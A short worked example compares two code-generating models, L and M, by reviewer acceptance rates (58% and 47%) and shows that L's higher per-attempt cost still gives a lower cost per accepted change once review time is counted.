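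Suppose reviewers accept 58% of L's changes and 47% of M's. The 11-point lead is slightly larger than its margin of error, so L is probably better on this team's work, though the true lead could be quite small. L may still be the better choice even if it costs more per attempt. If an attempt costs $4 with L and $1.50 with M, and each review takes $20 of a programmer's time, an accepted change costs about $41 with L ($24 ÷ 0.58) and $46 with M ($21.50 ÷ 0.47). L is cheaper overall because the team spends less time reviewing changes it rejects.
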